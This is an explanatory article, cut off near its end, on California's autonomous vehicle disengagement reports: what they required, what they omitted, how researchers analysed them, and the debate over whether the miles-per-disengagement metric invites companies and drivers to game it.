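# Autonomous vehicle disengagement reports as records of failures caught by a human

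## What is a disengagement, and what did California require companies to report?

Disengagement reports were yearly filings in which companies testing self-driving cars on California's public roads listed each time the automated driving failed, or the person at the wheel had to take over for safety. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) required them from 2014 until April 2026 and published them each year. Whether they amount to a list of machine errors that people caught depends first on what the state asked companies to report.

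*Understanding Safety Challenges of Vehicles Equipped with Automated Driving Systems (ADS)*, a study for the US Department of Transportation by Khan, LeMaster and Najm (2024), lists driving situations that companies described in their reports for 2022. In one, a test car was changing into a lane of stopped or slow traffic without slowing down. The test driver, a trained person in the driver's seat, can brake or steer to take control from the system, which is called a takeover. A takeover is safety-critical if a crash was likely without it, and precautionary if the car still had plenty of room and the driver preferred not to wait and see. A short written description seldom lets a reader tell which kind it was.

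### The test driver's job

An automated driving system is the hardware and software that together do all the driving while engaged. The system works out where the car is (localization), detects the road and the objects around it (perception) and estimates what other road users will do next (prediction). It then chooses a path (planning) and steers, accelerates and brakes along that path (control). An error at any stage can affect the later ones. For example, a system that correctly detects a cyclist but wrongly predicts that the cyclist will stop may plan a turn across the cyclist's path and carry out that turn exactly as planned.

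California's rules apply to systems at Levels 3 to 5 of a scale drawn up by SAE International, an engineering society. The scale runs from 0 (no automation) to 5 (a car that can drive itself wherever a person could). At Level 3, the system does all the driving in certain conditions, but a person must be ready to take over when alerted. A Level 4 system needs no such person within the places and conditions its makers designed it for. The levels below 3 include driver-assistance products that steer and keep their distance from other vehicles while the driver watches the road. A car built for Level 4 still counts as Level 4 during testing, even though a person supervises it throughout.

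The ordinary testing permit requires this supervision. Under the 2014 rules, which Autoblog's *No sleeping in your autonomous car, warns California* (2014) reprinted in full, the test driver had to sit in the driver's seat and either drive or actively monitor the car, ready to take physical control at any time. Drivers had to have held a license for three years, with no more than one violation point and no at-fault injury crash in that time, and have no conviction for impaired driving in the previous ten years. The company had to train them in the limits of its system and in recovering from hazardous situations, and to match each driver's experience to the maturity of the technology. It also had to test the cars under controlled conditions before taking them onto public roads.

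Monitoring is demanding. The California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*, which explains its 2026 rules, describes a test driver who watches the surroundings, how the car's brakes and steering respond, and the automated system's decisions, all at once. The driver has to notice that the system is about to do something wrong, usually with no warning from it, and act in time.

Safety engineers use the term safeguard for anything that can keep a failure from causing harm. The test driver is one of several safeguards. The system may also correct its own error, a separate emergency-braking function may stop the car, or a motorist in the next lane may brake. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not, whether because a safeguard worked or by luck. Even when a takeover follows a real error or a near miss, therefore, the driver may not have been the only thing that prevented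 a crash.

### The two branches of the definition

California required companies to report only some takeovers. The DMV defined a disengagement as a deactivation of automated mode either "when a failure of the autonomous technology is detected" or when safe operation required the test driver to switch the system off and take manual control immediately. The amendment history in the California Code of Regulations' *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode* shows that this wording took effect in September 2014 and was still in force in 2025.

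The failure branch covers cases in which the system's self-checks find a fault and the car hands back control. It can apply even when nothing on the road is dangerous. A lost sensor signal on an empty street qualifies, and on a plain reading a false alarm does too. A disengagement triggered by a false alarm can itself create danger, as it did in October 2021, when a Pony.ai test car hit a road divider and a traffic sign within 2.5 seconds of its automated system shutting down. Federal investigators traced the shutdown to tiny numerical rounding errors, which could cause a diagnostic function to wrongly indicate that the car had lost track of its position, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a background paper for a legislative hearing. The car's estimate of its position had been correct.

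The safety branch is the one that might record a driver's catch. It made a takeover reportable if safe operation required it, which is a claim about what the car would have done otherwise. The DMV supplied no test for deciding this, such as a minimum distance, a time to collision or a standard of proof. Each company judged its own cases and, as Khan and colleagues note, had its own idea of what was reportable. Some companies replayed events in simulation before deciding, which has its own problems.

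The DMV chose the narrow wording in 2014 so that companies would not have to report routine switches to manual driving. A test driver who turns the system off at the end of a shift, or to pull into a charging station, has taken over, but the rule does not count this as a disengagement. Twelve years later, the DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* described the old requirement as having covered "any deactivation of autonomous mode, including precautionary or routine interventions", which is clearly broader than the regulation's text. That description may fit what some companies had been filing better than what the rule required, and this discrepancy is one reason to be careful with the totals.

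In April 2018 California began to allow tests with nobody in the driver's seat, so the definition of a disengagement had to be extended. For a driverless car, it meant a deactivation needed for the safety of the vehicle, its occupants or the public. The person who intervened might be a passenger or a remote operator monitoring the car through a communication link.

### What went into a report

Companies reported each disengagement on one row of a standard form, California DMV's *Annual Report of Autonomous Vehicle Disengagement* (2020). They entered the date and the vehicle's identification number, and ticked boxes for whether the car could operate without a driver and whether a driver was present. They also recorded whether the system, the test driver, a remote operator or a passenger initiated the disengagement. They gave the type of road, from interstate to parking facility, and described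 the facts that caused the disengagement. A separate part of the form listed each car's monthly miles in automated mode from December to November. Dividing those miles by the number of disengagements gives miles per disengagement, the figure that news coverage of the reports usually leads with.

The 2014 version also required companies to report whether a disengagement resulted from a planned test of the technology, and how much time passed between the car's alert and the driver taking control. In 2018 the DMV dropped both requirements and began requiring companies to report who initiated the disengagement (California DMV, *Order to Adopt*). The elapsed time had been the only entry that measured the driver's performance, but it applied only when the car had raised an alert, so it could reveal little about cases where a person noticed an error the system had missed.

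Companies reported 8,216 disengagements for 2022 and 6,562 for 2023, and Khan and colleagues calculate that drivers initiated 86 percent of them. The drivers' reasons are harder to determine. The DMV wanted plain-language descriptions detailed enough for a non-technical reader to understand what had happened, but it offered no standard categories, and companies used stock phrases. The 2022 reports contain only 238 distinct descriptions, and the 2023 reports contain 304. Apple filed about 73 percent of the 2022 total and about half of the 2023 total, so how it described disengagements strongly affects any statewide figure.

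Khan and colleagues sorted the descriptions by the part of the driving task that had gone wrong. Prediction accounted for about 24 percent of the disengagements whose cause they could identify, planning for 21 percent, perception and general hardware or software trouble for 17 percent each, control for 11 percent, and localization for 9 percent. Factors outside the system, such as another driver's illegal maneuver, made up about 1 percent. The researchers treat these categories as descriptions of what the system did badly, since the wording rarely identifies a root cause. The ranking was also unstable, with prediction rising from 19 percent in 2022 to 30 percent in 2023, a year in which some companies left the program and others joined it.

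The form had no field for how close the car had come to hitting anything. A company could mention a distance or a speed in its description, but the DMV did not ask for either, or for an estimate of what would have happened if the driver had done nothing.

This omission matters to anyone who wants to record these events alongside failures of other AI systems. The OECD, an intergovernmental organization of mostly wealthy countries, defines an AI incident as an event in which an AI system's development, use or malfunction leads to harm, such as injury or property damage. It defines an AI hazard as an event that could plausibly lead to such harm. An error that a test driver corrects before it causes harm is therefore at most a hazard, and a precautionary takeover on an empty road may be neither.

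### What stayed out

The reports excluded driving on private roads, testing in other states, simulation, and any system below Level 3, according to California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (2026), the press release for the last full year of data. A company could test its newest software on a closed track or in Arizona, and California's figures would not include the takeovers there.

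The release also lists a larger exclusion, driving under a deployment permit. A testing permit lets a company develop and assess its cars on public roads, but the company may carry members of the public only if nobody pays. To run a commercial robotaxi service, it needs a deployment permit from the DMV, and once it drove under one, it no longer had to report disengagements. The text of a 2024 bill, California Legislature's *AB3061*, stated that the DMV neither collected nor reported data after a company moved to full deployment. This was accurate for disengagements but slightly too strong as a general claim, because companies kept sending the DMV crash reports that its rules did not require, according to the California State Assembly paper.

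The effect on the record was large because one company did most of the driving. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, drove 61.5 million miles in California between the start of 2023 and the third quarter of 2025, 32.3 million of them with passengers. Over nearly the same period, all companies combined logged roughly 23 million test miles. Escalon Times' *Test miles logged by autonomous vehicle permit holders* lists more than 9 million for the year to November 2023 and about 4.5 million for the following year, and the total for the year to November 2025 was more than 9 million. Even if Waymo had driven all of those test miles, more than half of its California driving would have fallen outside the reports.

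The most mature cars, operating at the largest scale, stopped appearing in the reports as soon as they entered commercial service. Nobody can tell from the reports alone whether a system that needed few takeovers in testing later drove safely without a driver.

Much of the testing had also become driverless. In the last full reporting year, from December 2024 to November 2025, 4.192 million of the more than 9 million test miles had no test driver in the car, up from 552,895 of 4,498,066 the year before. Test drivers could therefore have caught failures only in the remaining half or so of the final year's miles. Waymo reported 174 disengagements in 3.35 million miles, or one every 19,234 miles, according to *New CA DMV Numbers Show Uber Robotaxi Partner Nuro Could Not Go*, a press release from Consumer Watchdog, an advocacy group critical of the industry. Those miles appear to be the ones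 with a test driver aboard. The DMV cautions that it did not design the reports for comparing companies.

That was the last full year under the old rule. On April 28, 2026, the DMV adopted regulations that replaced the disengagement report with other filings, including a system failure report for takeovers prompted by a malfunction or degradation of the system.

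## How far do the reports mix cautious takeovers with dangerous ones?

Some companies mentioned the driver's caution in their reports. Uber gave the cause of one disengagement, on March 1, 2018, as "Precautionary Takeover or Operator Discretion". *Disengagement Cause-and-Effect Relationships Extraction Using an NLP Pipeline* (Zhang, Yang and Zhou, 2021) lists that entry with five others from the filings of 2014 to 2020. Volkswagen wrote "Planner not ready", Tesla "Follower Output Invalid", Waymo "Disengage for a software discrepancy" and Apple "Motion planning timed out". EasyMile, a maker of driverless shuttles, reported that its software had detected a collision hazard ahead and triggered an emergency stop.

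None of these entries shows how close the vehicle came to a crash. Motion planning can time out while a car waits at a red light or while it approaches a stalled truck. EasyMile's entry mentions a hazard, but the hazard could have been a child or a plastic bag, and the software made the stop, so the driver didn't catch a failure. Uber's phrase could describe a driver who saw trouble developing or one who preferred to drive.

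Longer descriptions help only a little in telling cautious takeovers from dangerous ones. *Areas of Improvement for Autonomous Vehicles* (Ward, 2024) reproduces a 2023 entry in which the driver disengaged after judging that the car was too close to the lane boundary. The entry gives the root cause as "object, lane detection or other issue" and adds that the roads were dry. A reader learns what worried the driver, but not how close the car was to the line, whether there was traffic in the next lane, or whether the car had already begun to correct itself.

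In 2018 the DMV made eight companies explain the vague wording in their reports for 2017. Waymo had often cited a "perception discrepancy". According to Consumer Watchdog, Waymo explained that this meant part of the car's perception system, such as a camera or a lidar (a laser sensor that measures distance), had failed to detect an object correctly. Some of the new details were more alarming than the original wording, which shows that a bland phrase can hide a serious error as easily as a trivial one. *California Reports Highlight Autonomous Cars' Shortcomings* (Edelstein, 2018) describes a Waymo car that missed a sign forbidding right turns on red. Cars from Cruise, General Motors' self-driving subsidiary, had planned a turn into a lane without enough room and braked too gently for a stop sign. Baidu's had been slow to recognize pedestrians.

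The improvement was limited. Consumer Watchdog's *Robot Cars On Average Required A Human Takeover Every 14 Miles Driven* quotes an entry from the following year's reports that still cites a perception discrepancy. The entry adds, almost word for word, the definition that Waymo had given the DMV, so the explanation had become part of the stock phrase. Companies could attach further information about causes, but the California DMV's form made this optional.

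The wording also depended on the prompts that companies gave their test drivers. Khan and colleagues observed that these prompts varied widely in detail and that some changed between 2022 and 2023. Two drivers who corrected the same error could therefore leave quite different records. The researchers also note that companies told drivers to disengage if they had any doubt, and that in many cases drivers did so "out of an abundance of caution", but do not estimate how many.

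### Where companies drew the line

A second kind of mixing happened before anyone wrote a description, when each company decided which takeovers had been necessary for safe operation. One omission came to light after someone in San Francisco wrote on Twitter in November 2017 that a Cruise car named Pickle had run a red light. Jalopnik's *California's Autonomous Car Reports Are The Best In The Country* followed up on the case. Cruise said that the light had turned red while the car was crossing the crosswalk, and that the driver had then taken over to avoid blocking the crosswalk.

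Jalopnik's reporter thought the takeover met the state's definition of a disengagement, but could not find it in Cruise's report. Cruise replied that the system had not failed and that the driver had no immediate safety reason to intervene, so neither part of the definition applied. This reading is defensible, and it excluded a precautionary takeover of the kind that raised other companies' totals. It also meant outsiders had to trust Cruise's judgment of what was dangerous.

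That trust mattered, because the takeovers left out may have far outnumbered those reported. For November 2016, Cruise listed six "qualifying" disengagements in nearly 2,300 miles of driving in San Francisco, or about one every 380 miles. An anonymous source involved in its testing at the time said that a single car would normally have four or five safety-related disengagements in several dozen miles. The source may have used "safety-related" loosely, but the two rates differ by a factor of at least ten. Companies also differed on whether to count routine switches to manual driving at the beginning and end of a drive, which the chipmaker Nvidia did and Nissan did not.

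Apple changed its threshold partway through its first report, which makes the effect easy to measure. Under its early policy, drivers took over whenever the car met a situation beyond its proven abilities, such as a construction zone or an approaching emergency vehicle, and at any other time they thought necessary. According to AppleInsider's *Apple's self-driving vehicles disengage frequently by design, reveals letter to DMV*, this policy resulted in 40,198 manual takeovers and 36,359 disengagements by the software over 24,604 miles in automated mode between April 2017 and June 2018, or about one disengagement every third of a mile.

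From July 2018, Apple reported only "important disengagements", meaning those that might have led to a safety-related event or a traffic violation. It counted 28 of them in the next 56,135 miles, or one every 2,005 miles. In two of the 28, another motorist had hit Apple's car.

The reported rate improved about 6,200-fold from one month to the next, which no plausible change in the software could explain. As a rough estimate, if important disengagements had been as frequent before July as after it, they would have made up about 12 of the 76,557 entries from the first 24,604 miles, and some of those 12 would have involved only a possible traffic violation. The real number could have been several times higher, since the software was younger and the routes may have differed, but it would still have been a tiny fraction of the entries.

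Apple told the DMV that it expected to focus on important disengagements in future reports. Yet it filed 5,982 disengagements for 2022 and 3,194 for 2023, according to data from Khan and colleagues. Bigelow (2019), in *Self-Driving Test Miles Zoom In California*, called Apple's first report a cautionary tale about the ambiguities in these filings. *Apple's Self-Driving Car Performance May Not Be So Bad After All* (MacRumors, 2019) noted that Apple would rank much better if other companies used a similar threshold, but readers could not tell whether they did.

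One or two companies with a low threshold could also distort the figures for the whole state. Consumer Watchdog calculated from the 2018 reports that test cars needed a human takeover every 14 miles on average. Uber reported 70,165 of the 145,402 disengagements in that average, and Apple reported 69,769. Together they accounted for 96 percent of the disengagements but less than 6 percent of the miles. Without them, the average would have been about one every 350 miles.

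In its February 2026 release, the California DMV warned against comparing companies. Claims Journal's *California Releases Autonomous Mileage Reports Car Makers Love to Hate* (2020) quotes a similar warning. One reason for the warning is that companies use different thresholds, and another is that they drive in different conditions. Cruise did almost all its testing on San Francisco streets, and a company executive whom Bigelow quotes said it deliberately looked for the hardest situations. Another company might spend most of its miles on highways.

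In the 2025 figures, Amazon's robotaxi company, Zoox, reported 20 disengagements in 1,213,646 miles, or one every 60,682 miles, according to Consumer Watchdog. Waymo had one every 19,234 miles, a rate about three times as high. Zoox's cars may have driven better, but they may also have had easier routes, or the company may have read "safe operation" more narrowly.

Bigelow considers the reports useful for comparing a company with its own past. This seems more reliable than comparing different companies, but only if the company keeps its threshold, routes and instructions to drivers roughly constant. Cruise's miles per disengagement rose from 7,635 in the first half of 2019 to 20,110 in the second. Cruise attributed this to a combination of upgrades and "revamped testing procedures", according to VentureBeat's *California DMV releases latest batch of autonomous vehicle disengagement reports*.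 Upgrades would make the car better, but new testing procedures could reduce the number of disengagements without changing how the car drives.

Nuro, which is developing a robotaxi with Uber and the carmaker Lucid, reported 103 disengagements in 210,544 miles in 2024 and 244 in 157,561 miles in 2025, so its miles per disengagement fell from 2,044 to 646. Chance is an unlikely explanation, since at the 2024 rate Nuro's 2025 mileage would have produced only about 77 disengagements. The totals do not show the cause. The software may have become worse, or Nuro may have moved to harder streets, put a new vehicle on the road, or told its drivers to intervene earlier. Harder streets and earlier interventions would be ordinary parts of a careful test program. Consumer Watchdog presented the fall as evidence that the technology was not ready, and published no explanation from Nuro.

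### What researchers recovered from the filings

Early researchers mostly used the reports to relate disengagements to mileage and crashes. In 2016 Dixit and colleagues analyzed the first batch, which covered September 2014 to November 2015. They found that crashes increased with miles driven, as Ward recounts, and that the monthly number of takeovers by drivers closely tracked the number of disengagements by the system. They also studied how quickly drivers took control after an alert, a figure companies still had to report at the time. *Automated Vehicle Crash Sequences* (Song, Chitturi and Noyce, 2021) reports that this study and two later ones put the average at 0.83 to 0.87 seconds.

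In 2018 Favarò and colleagues extended the data to January 2017 and found one crash for every 178 disengagements. They also thought the regulation's wording and structure made the data less clear and less useful. The same year, Banerjee and colleagues examined 5,328 disengagements and 42 crashes from over a million miles of driving between 2014 and 2017. They sorted the descriptions by keyword and traced most disengagements to problems of perception, decision-making and control in the cars' machine-learning systems.

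Song and colleagues report Banerjee's results as showing that 0.8 percent of disengagements led to crashes, a figure that appears to come from dividing the 42 crashes by the 5,328 disengagements. They also report that only 23 percent of the crashes involved a disengagement, so the share of disengagements that ended in a crash would be closer to 0.2 percent.

Neither percentage measures how dangerous the takeovers were. If a company reports thousands of cautious takeovers, the ratio of crashes to disengagements falls, even though the driving has not changed. The ratio also cannot separate a takeover that prevented a crash from one that prevented nothing, because both count as disengagements without a crash.

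By 2020 the number of cautious takeovers had become a practical problem for researchers. Boggs, Arvin and Khattak collected 159,840 disengagements from September 2014 to November 2018, covering 3.67 million miles and 124 crashes. They then removed about 147,000 entries from two companies, which Zhang and colleagues identify as Apple and Uber, because the companies gave every takeover by a driver the same description, "operator takeover". They also removed planned tests, events in parking facilities and entries with an unclear cause or initiator.

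This left 5,731 disengagements, less than 4 percent of the original set. Boggs and colleagues used logistic regression, which estimates how factors change the odds of an outcome, to study when the driver rather than the system initiated the disengagement. Drivers initiated 75 percent of the disengagements, according to Khan and colleagues' summary of the work. Planning problems caused 35 percent and hardware or software problems 26 percent. These results cover the companies that wrote varied descriptions and exclude those that recorded the most takeovers.

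Later researchers automated the text analysis because the reports contain thousands of near-identical descriptions. Zhang and colleagues started with the filings from 2014 to 2020, excluded Apple, Uber and any description shorter than five words, and kept 14,282 entries. They then trained a language model to pick out the words that expressed a cause and those that expressed an effect. It scored 0.90, where 1 is perfect agreement with human labels.

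Their results include the closest thing in this literature to a count of precautionary takeovers. Test drivers initiated 7,761 of the 9,511 cases that the researchers tabulated by initiator and cause. The researchers attributed 1,534 of those, about one in five, to the driver, a category that covers discomfort with the system and distrust of it. This figure probably underestimates precautionary takeovers, because it excludes Uber, which used the word "precautionary" itself, and because an early takeover prompted by a planning error would be counted under planning. The category is also not purely precautionary, since discomfort can be a response to real danger.

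Khan and colleagues summarize a study of the 2021 reports that classified more than 2,500 disengagements. It attributed 69 percent to insufficiencies, meaning that the system worked as built but its design or performance fell short. Another 14 percent came from faults such as software crashes. Because the written entries were often ambiguous, the researchers also watched over ten hours of public road-test videos. The videos gave them a better idea of what such errors look like, but not of what had happened in any particular entry.

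Ward reduced 6,584 entries in the 2023 reports to 312 unique descriptions. He used topic modeling, which finds words that tend to occur together, and then had an algorithm sort the descriptions into eight clusters, which he named by hand. More than half of all entries, 3,566, fell into a cluster he called deviations from safety protocol. He attributed 1,926 of these to incorrect predictions that led to an unsatisfactory motion plan.

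The number of disengagements attributed to prediction in 2023 may mostly reflect one company's wording rather than a weakness in self-driving cars generally. Khan and colleagues found that 60 percent of Apple's 3,194 disengagements that year concerned prediction. Apple accounted for about 1,900 of the 1,980 disengagements in that category across all companies.

Khan and colleagues also tested whether a general-purpose language model could do the sorting. They gave Google's Gemini Pro labeled examples from 2022 and asked it to classify the 2023 entries. Its labels matched the human ones for 95 percent of all entries, but for only 74 to 78 percent of the distinct descriptions, because frequently repeated phrases raised the first score. A better model could close that gap, but it would still have only what the driver or the company had written to work from. Ward mentions an attempt to turn filings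 up to 2022 into virtual test scenarios, which was similarly limited because many entries did not contain enough information to reconstruct the situation.

Researchers were still analyzing the filings in 2025. *Disengagement Analysis and Field Tests of a Prototypical Open-Source Level 4 Autonomous* (Seegert, Oefinger and colleagues, 2026) reviews several of these studies. Ansarinejad, Gaweesh and Ahmed applied large language models to the descriptions, and Ali, Castro and Varchetto trained algorithms to predict a disengagement's cause from the manufacturer, the location and who initiated it. Skokan and Mareček, whose data ran to 2024, criticized the state's definition as ambiguous, much as Favarò had seven years earlier. Seegert and colleagues add that the companies' software is proprietary, so outsiders cannot trace a disengagement to the code that caused it.

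### A field test that graded every takeover

Seegert and colleagues, at the Technical University of Munich, had the information that California's reports leave out. Over four days in September 2025 they ran a Volkswagen van on an adapted version of Autoware, an open-source automated driving system. The van completed 26 rides and 236 km in automated mode on a route of city streets, rural roads and highway. A test driver sat behind the wheel, and a remote operator could also intervene. The researchers recorded 30 disengagements, or one every 7.9 km.

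The van stored its sensor data and the main inputs and outputs of each software module. After the rides, an expert reviewed each scene, worked out the chain of causes and assigned the event to one of five levels.

| Level | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Critical safety failure | A collision, a departure from the road or another serious hazard was imminent, and an accident was highly probable without the takeover |
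| Precautionary (recoverable) | The system was misbehaving for a limited time but would probably have returned to a safe state by itself |
| Regulatory violation | The takeover prevented only a breach of traffic rules, with no immediate physical danger |
| Operational deadlock | The car had stopped safely but could not plan a way to continue |
| False positive intervention | The system was driving safely and legally, and the driver acted out of discomfort or caution |

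The second level includes only precautionary takeovers that involve a real error. A precautionary takeover when the car is doing nothing wrong falls into the last level.

Six of the 30 disengagements were false positives and eight were deadlocks, most of them behind vehicles parked in the lane. Three prevented traffic violations after the software misread a red light. The other 13 were classed as critical or precautionary. In eight of these, the software lost track of something it had already detected. One time it lost a bus directly ahead, and the planner accelerated the van toward it. In two more, another vehicle hid a road user until the van had too little time to react, as when a bus hid an oncoming car during a left turn. The link between the software and the vehicle failed twice while the van was steering, and the van nearly hit the edge of the road. In the last case, the van's estimated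 position drifted by about two meters on a highway.

Even if all 13 were critical, the other 17, or 57 percent of the total, happened when no crash was imminent. For comparison, Google's engineers judged in 2015 that 13 of 69 driver-initiated disengagements had probably prevented a crash, according to Automotive Fleet. The Munich proportions come from a research prototype that needed help every few kilometers, so they should not be applied to Waymo or Zoox.

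The grading shows how much a reporting threshold can change the disengagement rate for the same driving. Counting every disengagement gives one every 7.9 km. Apple's "important" standard would include at most 16 (the 13 more serious events and the three traffic violations), or about one every 15 km. A rule that covered only imminent crashes would include 13 or fewer, an average of at least 18 km apart.

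Even with better records, Seegert and colleagues distinguished critical failures from recoverable ones using an expert's opinion about what the van would have done next. They acknowledge that their scale is subjective and suggest supporting it with measurements such as time to collision, the time left before two road users would meet if neither changed course. They also worked only from recordings, without the drivers' own accounts, which might have revealed something the sensors missed.

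Five of the six unnecessary interventions took place as the van approached an object that it had detected, and the sixth at the stop line of a traffic light. Seegert and colleagues attribute them to the driver's lack of trust, and suggest that the van should show more clearly how confident it is in what it has detected. But the driver had some reason for distrust, because the same software lost track of objects eight times during those 26 rides. From the driver's seat, a safe approach could look much like a dangerous one, and waiting to see whether the van would brake would have left less room to stop if it did not.

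## Does judging companies by the count change what drivers do?

If a test driver waits before taking over and the car corrects itself, the company has no disengagement to report, and its miles per disengagement go up. Critics of California's reports argued that public attention to this figure would encourage drivers to wait, which would make testing on public roads more dangerous.

The reports drew attention. When the filings for 2016 came out, Korosec (2017) described a race among developers whose claims outsiders could not check without data. Axios' *By the numbers* (2019) called Waymo "by far the leader" but also warned that comparing companies was dangerous. Crowe (2021) published a table ranking companies by miles per disengagement in *Cruise, Waymo lead way in Calif. autonomous vehicle testing*.

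A few takeovers decided the order at the top of that table. Waymo came first with 21 disengagements in 628,839 miles, or one every 29,945 miles. Cruise came second with 27 in 770,049 miles, or one every 28,520. Two more disengagements that year would have put Waymo behind Cruise. AutoX, a Chinese company, came third with two disengagements in 40,734 miles, and would have come first if it had reported only one. A company near the top therefore stood to gain if its drivers took over less often or its staff left takeovers out of the report.

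### How a company could raise its score

Suppose a car is approaching a stopped truck and has not begun to slow down. A cautious driver brakes early, and the company may have to report a takeover that turns out to be unnecessary. A driver who waits another second will often see the car brake by itself, but if it does not, the driver has less distance in which to stop.

Waiting would also leave fewer takeovers in the reports, and those that remained would on average be closer to a crash. Some would be close only because the driver had waited, so a report could describe a driver catching a real danger that an earlier takeover would have avoided.

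Chris Urmson, who led Google's self-driving team before becoming chief executive of Aurora, said that judging companies by the rate creates an "odd incentive". Claims Journal quotes him as saying that drivers would feel pressure when deciding whether to "engage", by which he may have meant either taking over from the automated system or switching it on. Leaving the system off on a difficult street also helps keep the rate low, but without adding danger.

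Companies can get a similar benefit by choosing easier roads. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor at the University of South Carolina, said that if he wanted to look good, he would drive many easy freeway miles in California and do his real testing elsewhere. Hawkins (2020), in *Everyone hates California's self-driving car reports*, quotes him saying that comparisons between companies create "perverse incentives". An article by the law firm Fenwick (2020) reports that some in the industry had accused competitors of switching to easier routes over time to appear to be making progress.

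Easier routes probably make testing safer for the public in the short term. They can cause harm later if a company learns too little about difficult streets, or if people conclude from a good score that its cars are ready for them. Companies did not always follow the incentive to choose easier routes. Waymo's miles per disengagement fell sharply in the 2021 filings, after it had introduced a new vehicle and moved much of its testing from Silicon Valley to San Francisco. Fenwick also argues that the reports discouraged simulation, because a company with few road miles would look unprepared. But according to the same article, Waymo was simulating 20 million miles a day.

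Staff can also improve the score after the drive by deciding that a takeover does not count. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) notes that some manufacturers left out takeovers they considered unnecessary, and Apple's change of threshold in 2018 showed how much such a decision can alter the rate. Leaving out takeovers this way makes the public data worse without making the driving more dangerous.

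Driving may be safer if drivers know that an unnecessary takeover will not count, because they then have less reason to hesitate. Waymo simulated what would have happened without each takeover and left out the harmless ones, according to *California Disengagement Reports reveal tidbits* by Brad Templeton, a self-driving car consultant. He thought this was probably the right approach, because a government report should not make drivers afraid to take over when they have doubts.

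### A driver who stopped intervening

The most direct evidence that a driver responded to the score comes from Starsky Robotics, a developer of self-driving trucks. In a HackerNoon article, the company says that early in its development it displayed miles per disengagement prominently on a large status board. Management had made clear that investors cared about this figure, and it improved for a few weeks.

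Starsky's chief technology officer then went out with the truck and discovered that it still had problems, but the test driver had stopped taking over unless it was threatening other traffic. The driver thought this was doing the company a favor. Starsky says the episode made it rethink its metrics and how it communicated with investors.

The story is more believable because it embarrasses the company, although Starsky told it while arguing that the figure means little without context. It shows that a driver can change behavior without being told to and that managers can mistake the result for better software, but it doesn't show how often this happens. Starsky's driver seems to have kept intervening when other people were at risk. The practice was still unsafe, because a truck can leave an empty highway and the driver could misjudge who was in danger.

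At Starsky, the pressure came from investors and a board on the company's own wall. Abolishing California's reports would not have removed it, because a company can count its own takeovers and show the result to investors. Starsky said it might still use the figure internally to compare software versions under similar conditions, though it preferred more direct measures, such as how well the truck stayed centered in its lane.

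### What the critics wanted instead

Philip Koopman, a Carnegie Mellon University engineer who specializes in automated vehicle safety, thinks the reports counted the wrong event. In *Road Testing Safety Metrics (Metrics Episode 3)* (2020), he argues that the greatest danger in testing arises when a driver should take over and does not. A falling number of disengagements could mean that the car makes fewer errors or that the driver misses more of them.

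Koopman wants companies to measure how well drivers pay attention throughout a shift. Some companies used two-hour shifts, and he suggests that people supervising automation may need shifts as short as 30 minutes. He also wants companies to check whether drivers took over correctly. A driver who swerves into the next lane may have known that the blind spot was clear, or may just have been lucky. Companies would also track traffic violations and near misses, especially those the driver did not correct, and would publish summary figures.

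Koopman has also described a hypothetical driver who lets the car run a red light late at night because the street is empty and the company wants to report few disengagements. This driver follows almost the same rule as Starsky's.

In *California Is Collecting the 2019 Robocar Disengagement Reports. It Should Stop* (2019), Templeton argues that the state should measure the safety of testing, in which the public has an interest, rather than the quality of the prototypes. A prototype that makes many mistakes can be safe to test if its driver corrects them all. He wants companies to tell drivers to disengage "if anything seems at all scary" (*California Disengagement Reports tell us a little more*, 2022), and he does not want the state to penalize companies for caution.

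Templeton adds that the government's interest is met as long as nobody is getting hurt. This is the weakest part of his position, because a company with a driver like Starsky's would pass that test until someone was hurt. Koopman's count of near misses could reveal the problem earlier. Templeton instead proposes making developers pay two or three times as much for a crash by a self-driving car as a negligent human driver would pay for the same crash. He acknowledges that it is hard to find a measure that companies would not try to manipulate.

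In a January 2020 blog post, "The Disengagement Myth", Kyle Vogt, Cruise's co-founder and chief technology officer, mainly objected to treating the disengagement rate as evidence that a car was ready for commercial use. According to Jalopnik's *Cruise CTO Says Safety Reporting For Self-Driving Cars Is Broken*, Vogt wrote that Cruise's drivers sometimes took over as a courtesy to other motorists, or out of caution when the car could have coped. He compared this to sitting in the back seat and feeling the urge to grab the wheel. He also accused companies of planning demonstration routes around cyclists and pedestrians to keep their counts low.

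Vogt called the reports "woefully inadequate for most uses beyond those of the DMV" and promised that Cruise would publish a statistically sound comparison of its cars with human drivers once the cars were ready for deployment. Crowe reports that the next year Cruise advertised its 28,520 miles per disengagement and said it had gone three months without a reportable one, a tenfold improvement on the same period a year earlier.

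Waymo changed its public position even more quickly. In February 2019 it announced that its disengagement rate had halved, and wrote that a lower rate "shows that our cars are getting better" at handling a wide variety of situations (Waymo, 2019). It added that disengagements in new territory were useful and that other data also mattered. A year later it said on Twitter that the metric "does not provide relevant insights" into its system's capabilities or distinguish it from competitors (Reuters, *Waymo joins critics of California's self-driving data reports*, 2020).

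In the filings released that day, Baidu reported six disengagements in 108,300 miles, or one every 18,050 miles, a better rate than Waymo's one every 13,219. The timing makes Waymo's criticism look self-serving, but Waymo repeated it in 2021, when it had the best rate in Crowe's table.

Waymo, Cruise and Aurora all had a commercial interest in getting rid of the measure or replacing it with data they chose themselves. Aurora's interest was the most obvious, since it had reported about one disengagement every 95 miles in 2019. Ziv Binyamini criticized the metric in a column for Automotive Testing Technology International and recommended tracking which driving scenarios a company had tested. He ran Foretellix, which sells a system for doing this. Templeton also had a professional connection to the industry through his consulting.

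Jim McPherson, a lawyer specializing in autonomous transportation, thought some of the companies' objections were valid but others seemed "disingenuous", because the companies did not explain their disengagements adequately. The incentive argument could still be right even though it serves the companies' interests, and Smith and Koopman, who had no cars in the rankings, also made it. Robbie Miller, a former Uber manager who had warned the company that its test drivers needed better training, also called miles per disengagement a bad metric, according to The Truth About Cars' *Uber Whistleblower* (2019).

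### The case for publishing imperfect data

Defenders of the reports replied that the public had no better source of information. When the 2016 data came out, Consumer Watchdog praised the DMV for publishing the reports and called them "the only way the public can find out" what companies were doing on public roads. After the 2017 data came out, the group's technology director, John Simpson, conceded that the reports gave "only a partial picture". Consumer Watchdog blamed this on testing in other states, such as Arizona and Pennsylvania, that required no such disclosure.

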